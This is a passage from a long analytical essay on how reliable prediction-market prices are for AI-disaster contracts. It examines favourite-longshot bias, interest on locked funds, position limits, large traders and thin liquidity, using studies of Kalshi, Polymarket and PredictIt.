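Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error. With interest, it added 0.12 points, so interest removed about 83% of the added error. That percentage is much less certain than it looks because it is the ratio of two small numbers. When Maresca measured prices by the midpoint between the best bid and offer, the longer wait added only 0.40 points in the last round, which was not statistically significant. There is little doubt about the effect on participation, which was far larger.

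Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the effect of long waits on accuracy. An extended version of Antweiler's model had predicted a bias of about 6 points for the same set-up. Maresca also credits Page and Clemen with an estimate of 4.7 to 10.9 points for markets with more than 100 days to run. Their text doesn't give that range, though it does report a 4.7-point gap at 20 cents for all their markets combined.

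The small error is also consistent with a wide range of prices at which nobody trades. For an agent who gives the event a 5% chance and can earn 8% elsewhere over two years, that range runs from 4.6 to 12 cents. She has no reason to correct a price within it, but the price won't rise to 12 cents unless somebody pushes it there. Maresca's agents were all instructed to maximise their wealth, and none liked long shots or wanted to make a point about the event. Some people on a real exchange do, so the lack of correction matters more there.

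Simulated traders also can't show how people behave while they wait. All the trading took place before the two-year wait, which was only described in the instructions. No agent needed its money early, worried that the exchange might fail or saw news that made it want to sell. The agents couldn't decline to open an account either. In trial runs, cautious agents mostly stayed out of the market, and Maresca removed them from the experiment. Long contracts may keep many cautious people off real exchanges, including some who know a good deal about AI.

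Finally, the agents disagreed only because they had seen different random draws, and 200 draws are enough to bring most estimates close together. Opinions on AI catastrophe vary far more, so even if interest tripled the money in a contract on it, the price would still depend on which camp supplied the money.

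## Can a price of a few cents be trusted?

Suppose a contract on an AI disaster trades at 4 cents when the true chance is 1%. An error of three percentage points would hardly matter on an election contract at 53 cents, but here it overstates the danger fourfold. Suppose also that a government could spend $20 million to prevent the disaster, which it thinks would cause $1 billion of damage. If it relied on the market price, it would calculate an expected damage of $40 million and pay for the precaution, even though the true figure is $10 million, half of what the precaution costs.

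If an event has a 1% chance of happening but Yes trades at 4 cents, then on average a buyer of Yes loses 75% of her money, while a buyer of No at 96 cents gains only 3.1%. The settlement discount is one reason why cheap contracts stay too expensive, but they also seem to be too expensive when settlement is only days away. Bets on outsiders in horse racing have long been overpriced too, and economists call this pattern the favourite-longshot bias.

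### How often do cheap contracts pay?

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found that buyers on Kalshi who paid 10 cents or less for a contract lost over 60% on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made small gains. The paper covers 46,282 contracts, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. It uses the last price before each contract closed and any available prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Counting the Yes and No sides separately gave 313,972 prices (the abstract calls these "over 300,000 contracts"), of which about a third were 10 cents or less. The wait for a payout can't be the main cause of the losses on cheap contracts, because they were larger on the final day, when there was hardly any wait.

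Becker found that Kalshi contracts priced at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time. That is only 0.82 percentage points below the 5% the price implies, but it means that buyers lost about 16% of their money on average.

The two Kalshi figures also cover different prices. If contracts at every price won 0.82 percentage points less often than their prices implied, buyers would lose 8% at 10 cents, 16% at 5 cents and 82% at 1 cent. If two thirds of the contracts cost 1 cent and the rest cost 5 cents, their percentage losses would average 60%. That mix is invented, but it shows that both figures could be right.

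Bürgi and colleagues found an average return of −20% across all prices before fees, even though one trader's loss before fees is always another's gain. The average can be negative because it counts every price equally, however much money was behind it. For example, if a Yes share costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time, its buyer loses 40% on average and the person who paid 95 cents for No gains 2.1%. The mean of the two returns is −19%, although the average loss and the average gain are both 2 cents.

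Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts, up to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have returned if the buyer had held it to the end. The answer depends on whether every dollar, every contract or every event has equal weight. (An election with twenty candidates is one event but twenty contracts.)

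| What has equal weight | Return below 5 cents | Return below 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −17.9% | −19.3% |
| Every contract | −0.5% | −6.3% |
| Every event | +8.0% | +4.1% |

Returns tended to be lower on events with many contracts and on events where people spent the most. Contracts below 5 cents, which probably include many on disasters, were close to fairly priced on average.

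The sign of the error can depend on the measure used. With every contract weighted equally, shares priced below 10 cents paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, but buyers still lost 6.3%. This can happen because a small shortfall on a very cheap share is a large percentage loss. Suppose a 1-cent share wins 0.5% of the time and an 8-cent share wins 9.5% of the time. On average, they win half a point more often than their prices imply, but their returns are −50% and +19%, so someone who puts the same sum into each loses about 16%.

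People who buy cheap contracts have lost money overall on both exchanges, but the size of the loss differs. The Polymarket loss of 19.3% has a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%, despite a sample of more than half a million contracts. A 1-cent share that wins returns a hundred times its price, so a few results in heavily traded events can swing the total.

Returns on cheap contracts also vary by subject. On Polymarket, buyers of cheap sports contracts made money, while buyers of cheap politics contracts lost 16% weighted by contract and 46% weighted by dollar. In the "Tech" category, which probably includes most questions about AI, buyers lost 21% weighted by contract and 19% weighted by dollar, though the interval for the dollar-weighted figure includes zero. These results suggest that a cheap AI contract is more likely to be overpriced than underpriced, but they don't provide a standard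 discount to apply to its price.

### Why might unlikely events cost too much?

People may simply overestimate small chances. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a model to Kalshi's returns in which

average belief = true chance + β × (50% − true chance)

The values of β that fitted best ran from 0.06 to 0.12, which the paper calls a modest bias. The effect is modest in the middle of the range. With β at 0.09, traders put an event with a 40% chance at 40.9%. But they put an event with a 1% chance at 5.4%, which is a large error for a disaster. The formula can't hold for the lowest probabilities, since it gives an impossible event a 4.5% chance. It was designed to match returns in bands about 10 cents wide, so it can't be used to tell whether a 3-cent price should be 2 cents or 1.

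The Polymarket data fit this explanation poorly at low prices. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the largest errors nearer the middle of the price range, whereas theories of misjudged probability usually predict them near 0 and 100%. Shares at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. Below 10 cents, the error never exceeded 0.53 points. The bias was also missing from sports markets, although one would expect people to misjudge small chances there too.

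Buyers of cheap contracts may know the odds and enjoy the gamble, as they might with a lottery ticket. To test this, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the tenth of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy cheap contracts. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's cheap purchases, so the habit persists. They lost 22.0% on those purchases, while other accounts lost 20.3%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat this as evidence against the idea that a group with unusual tastes sustains the bias. That conclusion seems premature, because if people who enjoy the gamble push a price up, everyone who buys at that price overpays, and we would expect similar losses.

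Another possible cause is impatience. On both exchanges, one trader, the maker, posts an offer and another, the taker, accepts it. Takers tend to pay a little more, and an extra cent raises the price of a 3-cent share by a third but the price of a 97-cent share by only about 1%. On Kalshi, takers lost 31.5% on average and makers lost 9.6%.

Makers lost money on cheap contracts too, so impatience cannot be the only explanation. An earlier draft, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), suggested a winner's curse, in which the maker who posts the most generous offer is often the one who most overestimates the event's probability.

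In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No, and that professional market makers profit from this. The preference for Yes could account for part of what looks like a longshot bias. Both biases would affect a disaster contract, because its cheap side is nearly always Yes. Researchers could separate the two by checking whether No shares at 3 cents, in markets on nearly certain events, lose as much as Yes shares at 3 cents.

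Fees are also a larger percentage of the stake on cheap shares. During the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged takers 7% of p(1 − p) per share, where p is the price in dollars. A taker paid 0.2 cents on a 3-cent share, almost 7% of the stake, and the same fee on a 97-cent share, where it was only 0.2% of the stake.

Minimum price steps can matter even more. Kalshi's prices in that period moved in whole cents, so Yes on a one-in-a-thousand disaster cost at least one cent, ten times its fair value. In an Aalto University thesis, Bergring attributes the bias to fees and price steps rather than bad judgement. He treats it as a liquidity premium, an extra return for people willing to take the other side of a trade.

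Polymarket's record suggests that fees and the minimum price step explain at most part of the losses on cheap shares. Buyers of these shares lost 20.8% of their money in markets with no reported fee, although the confidence interval includes zero. They lost 23.8% on shares that cost between 2 and 10 cents, where the minimum step matters less, and that interval excludes zero.

Whatever the cause, correcting the price is not very attractive to traders. Makers on Kalshi who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% per contract on average, but the standard deviation was 33%. A trader who buys No at 97 cents needs more than 32 wins to make up for one loss. She could spread that risk over hundreds of unrelated contracts on sports or the weather, but not over contracts on AI disasters, because one disaster might settle many of them at once.

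### Telling bias from the cost of locked money

If cheap contracts are overpriced because traders' money is locked up until settlement, the error should shrink as settlement approaches. It should also grow when interest rates rise and shrink when an exchange starts paying interest. Errors caused by misjudging probabilities or liking long odds need not follow these patterns. The most useful data would therefore be prices of the same long-running contracts just before and after a change in the interest paid, with no news in between about the events they cover. The Kalshi sample includes the start of interest payments in October 2024, but its prices all come from the last ten days of a contract, when interest matters least.

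Comparing contracts with different waits is easier but less conclusive. On Polymarket, money spent on cheap shares lost 10.9% when the market was due to close within a day, 15.1% within a week and 29.9% within 30 days. The cost of waiting could make losses rise this much. At 4% a year, waiting 30 days for a dollar costs about 0.3 cents. That is trivial for someone who pays 97 cents for No, but it is more than a quarter of the 1.17 cents that buyers of cheap shares paid on average. But the trend reverses when every contract has equal weight, with returns of −13.1%, −7.5% and +2.4%.

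A bias that grows with time to resolution can have causes other than locked-up money. In *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) studied contracts on a single day's highest temperature. Longshots were overpriced mainly when the contracts were far from resolving, even though traders never have to wait long for these contracts. In the last 1 to 12 hours, the main error was that favourites were priced too high.

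Longshot buyers lost 25.8% of their money in Polymarket events where traders can use the conversion rule to back several outcomes with the same dollar, compared with 9.8% in other events. If cash locked up as collateral kept longshots expensive, buyers should have lost less where conversion was allowed. The result is hard to reconcile with Gebele and Matthes's finding that conversion reduces the discount on near-certain No shares. But the two groups contain different events, and the confidence intervals for their losses overlap widely. Polymarket could determine how conversion affects prices by allowing it in randomly chosen events and comparing them with the rest.

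### Does one correction fit every subject?

If the bias were the same everywhere, a reader could correct any price with one formula. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested this on 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. The correction works on odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

corrected odds = c × (odds implied by the price)^b

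If b and c are both 1, prices need no correction. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so longshots cost too much and favourites too little. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. The constant c raises or lowers all the odds together.

Le estimated b on Kalshi for six subjects and nine waiting times. The last column here applies the longest-horizon value to a 3-cent price, with c set to 1:

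| Subject | b in the last hour | b at 1–2 days | b beyond a month | Corrected chance at 3 cents, beyond a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 0.2% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.74 | 0.2% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.37 | 0.8% |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 0.9% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.20 | 1.5% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 3.4% |

Political prices are too close to 50 cents at almost every horizon, and Le found the same on Polymarket. A political contract at 70 cents a week before it settles corresponds to a chance of about 83%. Weather prices are too far from 50 cents shortly before settlement, perhaps because traders overreact to the latest forecast. In the last hour, a weather contract at 70 cents corresponds to a chance of about 64%.

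The corrected chances for a 3-cent price vary by a factor of 14, depending on which subject one thinks AI resembles. They are also extrapolations, because Le left out every trade below 5 cents or above 95. If the constant c were 1.5 instead of 1, each chance would be almost 50% higher.

Le has no category for AI. On Polymarket, technology launches fell into a large "Other" group, which Le left out when comparing subjects. The pattern doesn't carry over to new subjects either, since Le's model did poorly at predicting subjects it had not seen. Even within politics, b ranged from 1.19 to 4.02 for contracts on governors, depending on the horizon, and Le estimates that about half of the variation across all the Kalshi estimates is noise.

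Studies also disagree on how subjects rank by longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker bias in politics than in most other subjects. Le's results may differ because Le gives more weight to large trades, and large political trades on Kalshi were priced especially close to 50 cents.

### A 3-cent price on an AI disaster

A reader who sees an AI disaster priced at 3 cents can reasonably conclude that traders think it unlikely, but not that they put its probability at 3% rather than 0.5%. The favourite-longshot bias makes the price more likely to be too high than too low. Cheap Kalshi contracts lost 60%, but that isn't a good reason to cut this price by as much, because those were mostly contracts on the weather, markets, politics and entertainment in their final days. A range from a few tenths of a percent to about 3% is a fairer reading of this evidence. That range allows only for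 this bias, and not for traders who doubt that they could collect after a disaster and so have a reason to pay less than they believe the share is worth.

Nobody can narrow the range by checking how such contracts have turned out. Suppose an exchange had settled 99 unrelated disaster contracts that traded at 3 cents, and all had paid No. If the true chance of each disaster were 3%, this would happen about 5% of the time, so the record would be fairly good evidence that the price was too high. But even if the true chance were 1%, all 99 would pay No only 37% of the time. An 80% chance of telling 1% from 3% at the same standard of evidence would require about 300 contracts.

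A yearly contract on one kind of disaster would take three centuries to produce a large enough sample. Listing more deadlines for the same disaster doesn't help much, because the outcomes are not independent. A catastrophe in 2028 would also settle the 2029 and 2030 contracts. Pooling AI accidents with earthquakes, epidemics and nuclear detonations would fill the sample sooner, but requires assuming that traders misprice them all in the same way. Le's findings on ordinary subjects give little reason to believe that.

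## Do position limits make prices better or worse?

A trader who is sure that a price is wrong can correct it only as far as her money allows, and some exchanges limit how much she may invest. The Iowa Electronic Markets let each trader invest at most $500. PredictIt set its limit at $850 per contract and had raised it to $3,500 by 2025. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer platforms set a separate limit for each contract, and that these limits can reach millions of dollars. Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, Kalshi announced that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million.

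The small limits at Iowa and PredictIt have a legal origin. Both markets operated under no-action letters, in which staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission agree not to pursue an exchange that keeps to certain conditions. Sethi (2015) notes in *Prediction Market Design* that PredictIt presented itself as an experimental research facility rather than an investment market. Small stakes fit that description and limit what an amateur can lose. Bürgi and colleagues point out that Kalshi's licence lets it operate without such limits.

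### Rich traders who are right, and rich traders who are wrong

Suppose 1,000 casual traders have $850 each and give an AI milestone a 40% chance, while twenty informed traders correctly give it a 60% chance. If the price is the average belief weighted by wealth, as in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, it depends on how much money the informed traders can bring to the market. With $100,000 each, they have $2 million of the $2.85 million in the market, and the price is 54 cents. If a position limit holds them to $850 each, they have $17,000 of $867,000, and the price is 40.4 cents.

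The second figure slightly understates their influence, because a cautious trader with only $850 would hold most of it back, while a rich one would stake the full $850. Correcting for this raises the price to 41.2 cents. With no limit, each informed trader would stake about $13,000 of her $100,000, so a limit of $13,000 would not change the price.

Now suppose the casual traders are right. The twenty are mistaken, or they want the milestone to look likely for reasons of their own. The prices stay the same but the errors change places:

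| Limit per trader | Price | Error if 60% is right | Error if 40% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $850 | 41.2 cents | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| $3,500 | 44.6 cents | 15.4 points | 4.6 points |
| $13,000 or more | 54.0 cents | 6.0 points | 14.0 points |

The limit reduces large traders' influence on the price whether they are right or wrong, so its effect on accuracy depends on how often they are right. In this example, abolishing the $850 limit would reduce the average squared error if the large traders were right more than about 38% of the time. The threshold is below one half because the price without the limit, 54 cents, is a compromise between the two groups' beliefs, while the price with the limit, 41.2 cents, is close to the casual traders' belief.

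The table leaves out anyone rich enough to bet against the twenty. If another twenty people with $100,000 each put the probability at 40%, the price without a limit would be 48.2 cents instead of 54. A limit that stops a wealthy manipulator also stops the wealthy traders who would profit from betting against them.

### Fees that look like effects of the limit

Much of the evidence on small limits comes from PredictIt, which had other rules that could distort prices. It took 10% of the profit on each winning trade and 5% of all withdrawals, and it used to admit at most 5,000 traders to a contract (Schmitz and Rothschild, 2019, *Understanding market functionality and trading success*). Suppose a trader is certain that shares priced at 95 cents will pay out, and she is right. She stakes $850 and makes $45 before fees. PredictIt takes $4 of her profit and another $45 when she withdraws the money,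 so she loses $4.

On those terms, traders who planned to withdraw their money afterwards would have lost money by betting against a disaster priced at 5 cents, even if the disaster was impossible, so they had no reason to push the price down. A higher limit would not have helped, because the loss grows in proportion to the stake.

Sethi (2016) found that PredictIt's prices for which party would win the presidency added up to 108%. Buying No on all three listed outcomes cost $1.96 and was sure to pay $2.00 before fees. If the three shares cost 42, 59 and 95 cents, for example, the 10% fee on profits from the two that pay would be at least 4.6 cents, more than the 4-cent gain. Sethi adds that such prices would never appear on the Iowa markets. Since Iowa's position limit was even lower than PredictIt's, PredictIt's fees seem a more likely cause than its limit.

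PredictIt's collateral rule also affected prices. Until late 2015, a trader who bought No on several candidates had to put up the full price of every share. PredictIt then began to require only enough to cover her largest possible loss, which freed money much as Polymarket's conversion rule does. In the market on the 2016 Republican caucus in Iowa, the candidates' prices at one point added up to more than $2. After the change, the sum fell to between $1.10 and $1.20, while the limit stayed at $850.

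Most people in that market never came near the $850 limit. Schmitz and Rothschild report that the average trader risked $122. The limit probably mattered more because it kept out professional firms, which could not cover their fixed costs with positions that small. Traders who risked more than $50 did not reliably earn better returns than those who risked less. Knowing the cheapest way to place a given bet was a better predictor of success. This is weak evidence against assuming that bigger traders know more, since $50 is still a small trade.

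### The 2024 presidential race

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compared eight forecasts of the 2024 presidential race over its final month. Kalshi and PredictIt supplied data, and both have an interest in how people judge their prices. The markets without a small position limit were Polymarket, Kalshi, the Betfair exchange and a group of British bookmakers. The last column of the table is a rough calculation of how each forecast would have scored if Donald Trump had lost.

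| Forecaster | Average chance of a Trump win | Brier score | Rough score if Harris had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four markets without a small limit | 57–60% | 0.166–0.185 | 0.33–0.36 |
| PredictIt | 53% | 0.219 | 0.28 |
| Three models based on polls | 50–51% | 0.241–0.252 | 0.25–0.26 |

PredictIt's score was closer to the poll models' scores than to the other markets' scores. Crane and Strumpf would expect this if the limit kept profit-seeking traders from holding enough of the market to set the price.

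But there was only one presidential race, and Trump won it. Every extra percentage point on Trump therefore improved a forecaster's score, whether or not there was a good reason for it. A narrow Harris victory would have reversed the ranking and made PredictIt look the most accurate. Trump's win was only about 1.08 times as likely if his true chance was 57% than if it was 53% (57/53), so it is very weak evidence for 57% over 53%. Scoring the forecasts every day for a month does not help, because all thirty scores depend on the same result.

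PredictIt scored nearly the same as Kalshi in the few other contests that both covered. It scored 0.193 to Kalshi's 0.182 on the presidential vote in Georgia and Wisconsin, and 0.119 to 0.117 on the Senate races in Arizona and Ohio. These contests attracted far less money on Kalshi than the national race did. A limit should do the most harm where it keeps out the most money from informed traders, so the pattern fits Crane and Strumpf's explanation. However, four contests in one election are too few to establish it.

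### Who sets the price when stakes are large?

The stronger part of their study concerns who traded. Critics had complained in 2024 that traders did not resemble voters. Crane and Strumpf reply that an unrepresentative crowd distorts the price only if its members also bet according to their own politics. In their model, the error is roughly proportional to

(how far traders differ from voters) × (how strongly a trader's politics affect her forecast)

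where both factors give more weight to people who stake more. A position limit matters because it makes these weights more equal, so casual traders count for more.

On Kalshi, casual traders bet badly and often along party lines. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris. The shares they bought in the two main contracts cost 43.8 cents on average, but only 27.5% of those purchases won. The 0.2% of users who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume. Their purchases cost 51.8 cents on average, and 50.8% of those purchases won.

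Crane and Strumpf did not know how individual Kalshi users voted, so they used the election results in each trader's postcode. The clearest comparison is between areas where one party won more than three quarters of the vote:

| Trades made | Extra share of money bet on Republicans by traders from Republican areas |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31 points |
| 2–10 | 37 points |
| 11–100 | 7 points |
| More than 100 | −2.5 points (indistinguishable from zero) |

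Much of the change in the last row comes from people who held positions on both sides of a contract. They supplied about four fifths of the most active group's volume. Active traders who bet mainly on one side still showed a gap of 20 points, so frequent trading does not seem to remove political bias. Prices are set mostly by traders who buy whatever looks cheap and sell whatever looks expensive, and they could not do this on any scale with an $850 limit.

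This does not prove that Kalshi's large traders knew more about the election than anyone else. Some may only have kept its prices in line with Polymarket's, which requires no opinion about how people will vote. Crane and Strumpf accept that they can't tell from their data where the price was first worked out.

For comparison, they examined 962 people who had traded PredictIt's 2016 contract on Trump against Hillary Clinton, when the limit was $850. This time they knew many traders' registered party. Registered Republicans bought 58% of their shares on Trump's side and registered Democrats 36%. Crane and Strumpf conclude that politics affects trading more when the limit is low. (Politics was not everything even there, since people who had donated to Clinton's campaign bought Trump more heavily, perhaps as insurance.)

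The comparison is limited because the 22-point gap comes from only 61 Republicans and 178 Democrats. The gap is also smaller than the one among Kalshi's casual traders in strongly partisan areas, which suggests that PredictIt's users were not unusually partisan. PredictIt may instead have lacked large traders to outweigh them. The PredictIt data cannot show whether its frequent traders were also less partisan, because they record each person's net purchases rather than individual trades.

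These results show which traders bought which contracts. For the limit's effect on prices, Crane and Strumpf refer to a 2026 working paper by Eric Zitzewitz, *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency*. A natural test would be to compare prices on PredictIt before and after it raised its limit from $850 to $3,500. Using a single exchange would avoid most of the differences between exchanges, provided that PredictIt did not change its other rules at the same time.

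### Thousands of contracts instead of one

A study with far more contracts, Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* (2025), found that 93% of PredictIt's contracts predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. It examined more than 2,500 political contracts in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign.

Unlike a Brier score for a single race, this measure gives a contract on a little-known speech the same weight as one on the presidency. It also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose traders on two exchanges are equally skilled and are right 97% of the time about safe seats and 55% of the time about close contests. If safe seats make up 90% of the contracts on one exchange and 30% on the other, the traders will be right about 93% and 68% of the time. Those figures are almost the same as PredictIt's and Polymarket's, even though the traders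 in this example are equally skilled.

The exchanges did list different kinds of contract. Kalshi and especially Polymarket had many on things like the exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a particular word, according to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025). After Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of contract, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, but PredictIt remained more accurate than both. This is evidence against the view that a low limit must make prices worse. However, adjusting for type may not fully adjust for difficulty, because contracts on the winner of a safe seat and of a close one count as the same type.

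Kalshi rejected the study. Its head of media relations told DL News (*Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*) that calibration was the true way to measure accuracy, and that Kalshi was almost perfect by that standard. This is a fair objection to the 67% and 78% figures, because if an exchange prices a hundred events at 67 cents and 67 of them happen, its prices are perfectly calibrated but it is right 67% of the time. But good calibration does not show that Kalshi's traders could tell likely events from unlikely ones as well as PredictIt's could.

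Clinton replied that the paper wasn't really about accuracy. He thought it more important that the exchanges priced the same contract differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, Harris and Trump prices did not add up to $1, which left room for arbitrage (buying both sides for less than the guaranteed payout). Kedrosky's *Kamala Harris, Prediction Markets, and the Limits to Arbitrage* describes a lasting gap of this kind between PredictIt and Polymarket, which baffled some traders there.

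A position limit can keep such a gap open. Suppose a Yes share on Harris costs 40 cents on an exchange with no limit and 46 cents on PredictIt. A trader buys Yes at 40 on the first exchange and No at 54 on PredictIt, paying 94 cents for a pair that is sure to return $1 before fees. With an $850 limit on the PredictIt side, she can buy about 1,570 pairs and make $94. PredictIt's fees can turn that profit into a loss. If Harris loses, they take more than 9 cents from each No share, and the trader loses 3.4 cents on every pair. Gaps can also occur without a limit. Rothschild and Pennock (2014), in *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets*, found that prices on Intrade and Betfair could lag behind each other, and neither exchange had a limit like PredictIt's.

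Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, takes Clinton and Huang's ranking as evidence that deregulation may bring in more money while making prices less reliable. The results are too ambiguous to support that conclusion. The exchange with the low limit did worse in the national race but better across thousands of contracts, and both findings come from the same few weeks of one election. A late swing towards one party affects most of the contracts at once, so 2,500 of them provide far less evidence than 2,500 independent contracts would.

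### Can one rich trader hold a price in the wrong place?

Smart and colleagues studied this with simulated traders, most of whom have between $100 and $1,000. In every period, each trader receives a noisy signal of the true value and combines it with her old estimate:

new estimate = (1 − s) × signal + s × old estimate

Here s measures stubbornness, and a biased trader's estimate is also off by a fixed amount. The simulation then adds a "whale", a biased trader with far more money than the rest. The whale moves the price in proportion to its share of all the money times the size of its error. If a whale had a fifth of the money and overestimated the event's probability by 30 points, a wealth-weighted price would be about 6 points too high.

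The distortion was temporary, but it lasted longer when the other traders learned slowly or copied the market price. In the formula, when stubbornness (s) is 0.3, the average in the simulation, an estimate that starts 10 points off is less than 1 point off after two periods, apart from noise. When s is 0.9, this takes 22 periods. Smart and colleagues suggest limiting trades or budgets where an exchange can enforce the limits.

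The simulated traders keep receiving signals that are right on average, an advantage that people betting on AI catastrophe lack. Election campaigns produce polls nearly every day, but people betting on a disaster by 2035 might see no comparable signal for years. A rich trader's mistake could therefore last much longer than it would in an election market.

The best-known whale of 2024 was a French trader called Théo, who had $42 million in bets on a Republican win in four Polymarket accounts, according to DL News. At one point he held more than 20% of all Yes shares in a Trump victory. Crane and Strumpf found that Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 points higher than Kalshi's during the last month, but they don't estimate how much of the gap he caused. Some observers suspected manipulation, though one of them, Rajiv Sethi, withdrew the suggestion once the trader's identity and motive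 were known. If Théo did raise the price, he improved Polymarket's score because Trump won, but the same trades would now be the standard argument for a limit if Trump had lost.

His four accounts also show that a limit would be hard to enforce. PredictIt checks that each person has only one account. On an exchange that doesn't check, a rich trader can open a second account when the first reaches the limit, so the limit would mainly restrain traders who follow the rules.

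Someone seems to have tried to move Mitt Romney's price on Intrade in 2012. *Inside the Markets Aggregating Political Reality* cites research by Rothschild and Sethi to argue that other traders quickly corrected the price, because manipulation gives others a chance to profit. Crane and Strumpf cite the same two researchers for the finding that Intrade's prices leaned towards the views of the best-funded traders rather than the best-informed ones. Both findings can be true if the correction stops short of the right price.

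### One expert with strong evidence

People who doubt a market price are often asked why they aren't rich if they know better. *Limits of current US prediction markets (PredictIt case study)* gives PredictIt's limits and fees as the reason. This explanation applies better to some experts than to others, and the difference is large for AI risk.

Suppose 200 people with $850 each put the chance of an AI disaster at 2%. One researcher has $100,000 and strong evidence that the chance is 30%. With no limit, she would stake about $20,000 and raise the price to 12.4 cents. With a $3,500 limit she would raise it to 4 cents, and with an $850 limit to 2.5 cents, which a reader would probably take for noise. Even with the $850 limit, she would still have a reason to bet, because $850 buys 34,000 shares at 2.5 cents, and these are worth about $10,000 on average if the chance is 30% and the exchange can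 pay.

Suppose instead that the 200 put the chance at 12% and her evidence shows it is only 1%. She would buy No at about 88 cents. With an $850 limit and PredictIt's fees, the most she could gain is $57, and she would lower the Yes price by about a tenth of a cent. Even with no limit, she would have to stake $87,000 to lower it to 7.9 cents.

A limit in dollars therefore favours the Yes side of a disaster contract. At a price of 3 cents, it takes 32 people buying No up to the limit to match one person buying Yes up to the limit. This keeps the price too high if the danger is exaggerated, and it adds to the longshot bias, which usually pushes the price up too. An exchange that wanted to restrain large traders without favouring Yes could limit the number of shares instead.

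Position limits do not hold back an expert on Kalshi or Polymarket, where most real-money AI contracts trade. A limit in the millions makes no difference to a contract on which people have traded only $78,000 in total. She can move the price of such a contract a long way, but so can anyone else with a few thousand dollars, and readers cannot tell from the price whether an expert moved it. She might do better to publish her evidence. If it persuaded the 200 others to raise their estimate from 2% to 15%, the price would rise further than her $20,000 could push it.

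## How accurate are markets with little trading?

Total trading volume is only one meaning of liquidity, and probably not the most useful one. By June 2026, people had traded only $78,000 on Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027. Many readers would trust its price less than that of a presidential contract with hundreds of millions of dollars in trades, and that is often sensible.

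### Volume, depth and informed traders

Volume is the amount people have traded so far, and depth is the amount someone could buy or sell right now without moving the price much. Neither depends directly on how many traders know anything about the event. Two hobbyists can create a lot of volume by selling the same thousand shares back and forth for a month, without adding any information. A firm can add depth to a contract by posting large standing offers, even if nobody accepts them.

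A contract can go weeks without a trade and still have a good price. Suppose a trader offers to buy Yes shares at 11 cents and sell them at 14, so Polymarket displays the midpoint, 12.5%. After an AI company publishes strong test results, she raises her offers to 16 and 19 cents, and the displayed figure rises to 17.5% without a trade. If nobody had updated the offers, the page would still show 12.5%. Trading volume is the same in both cases, so a reader learns more from how recently the offers changed and how far apart they are.

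Thin trading harms accuracy when it leaves nobody with a reason to do research. Suppose an expert suspects that a contract priced at 12 cents is worth 20, but she would need a week of work, worth $5,000, to check. If other people's offers let her buy only $500 of Yes shares, at an average of 15 cents, she can expect to gain about $167, so she won't do the work and the price will stay at 12 cents.

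An informed trader needs someone to trade with. Crane and Strumpf cite a 1982 theorem by Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, which implies that rational traders who start from the same beliefs would not trade at all. Informed traders make their money from people who trade on hunches or for fun. But those people's trades also move the price, so theory alone doesn't determine whether busier markets should be more accurate.

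### One-day contracts on TradeSports

Tetlock (2008) found in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* that busier markets were no more accurate than quieter ones, and sometimes less so. He recorded the order books of TradeSports, a real-money exchange, about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. He kept only sports and stock-index contracts that settled within a day, and sorted them by spread, depth and volume.

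The favourite-longshot bias was about as large in liquid contracts as in illiquid ones, though the details depended on how liquidity was measured. Financial contracts with the tightest spreads had a bias of 5 or 6 percentage points, while those with the deepest order books had almost none.

Tetlock also tested resolution, meaning how well prices separate events that will happen from events that won't. If prices are calibrated, those furthest from 50% have the best resolution. He estimated that a financial contract priced at 75 with a 2-point spread would be priced at about 83 if it were less liquid, with a 4-point spread, and so its price would be more informative.

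Low liquidity may coincide with more informative prices without causing them, because traders withdraw their offers when they expect news, and the news then makes prices more informative. Tetlock therefore looked at changes in liquidity that came from unrelated events. When sports trading was busy, for example, the financial contracts became less liquid, perhaps because some traders were distracted, yet the contracts' prices became more informative.

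His explanation is that people leave standing offers in the order book and don't withdraw them when news arrives. During an event, when trades came in quick succession, traders who accepted standing offers gained more than 1% on average, at the expense of those who had posted them. The price could not fully adjust to the news until traders had taken the old offers. Before an event, when there was little news, the people who posted offers gained about 1% instead, and their offers kept uninformed orders from pushing the price away from its proper level.

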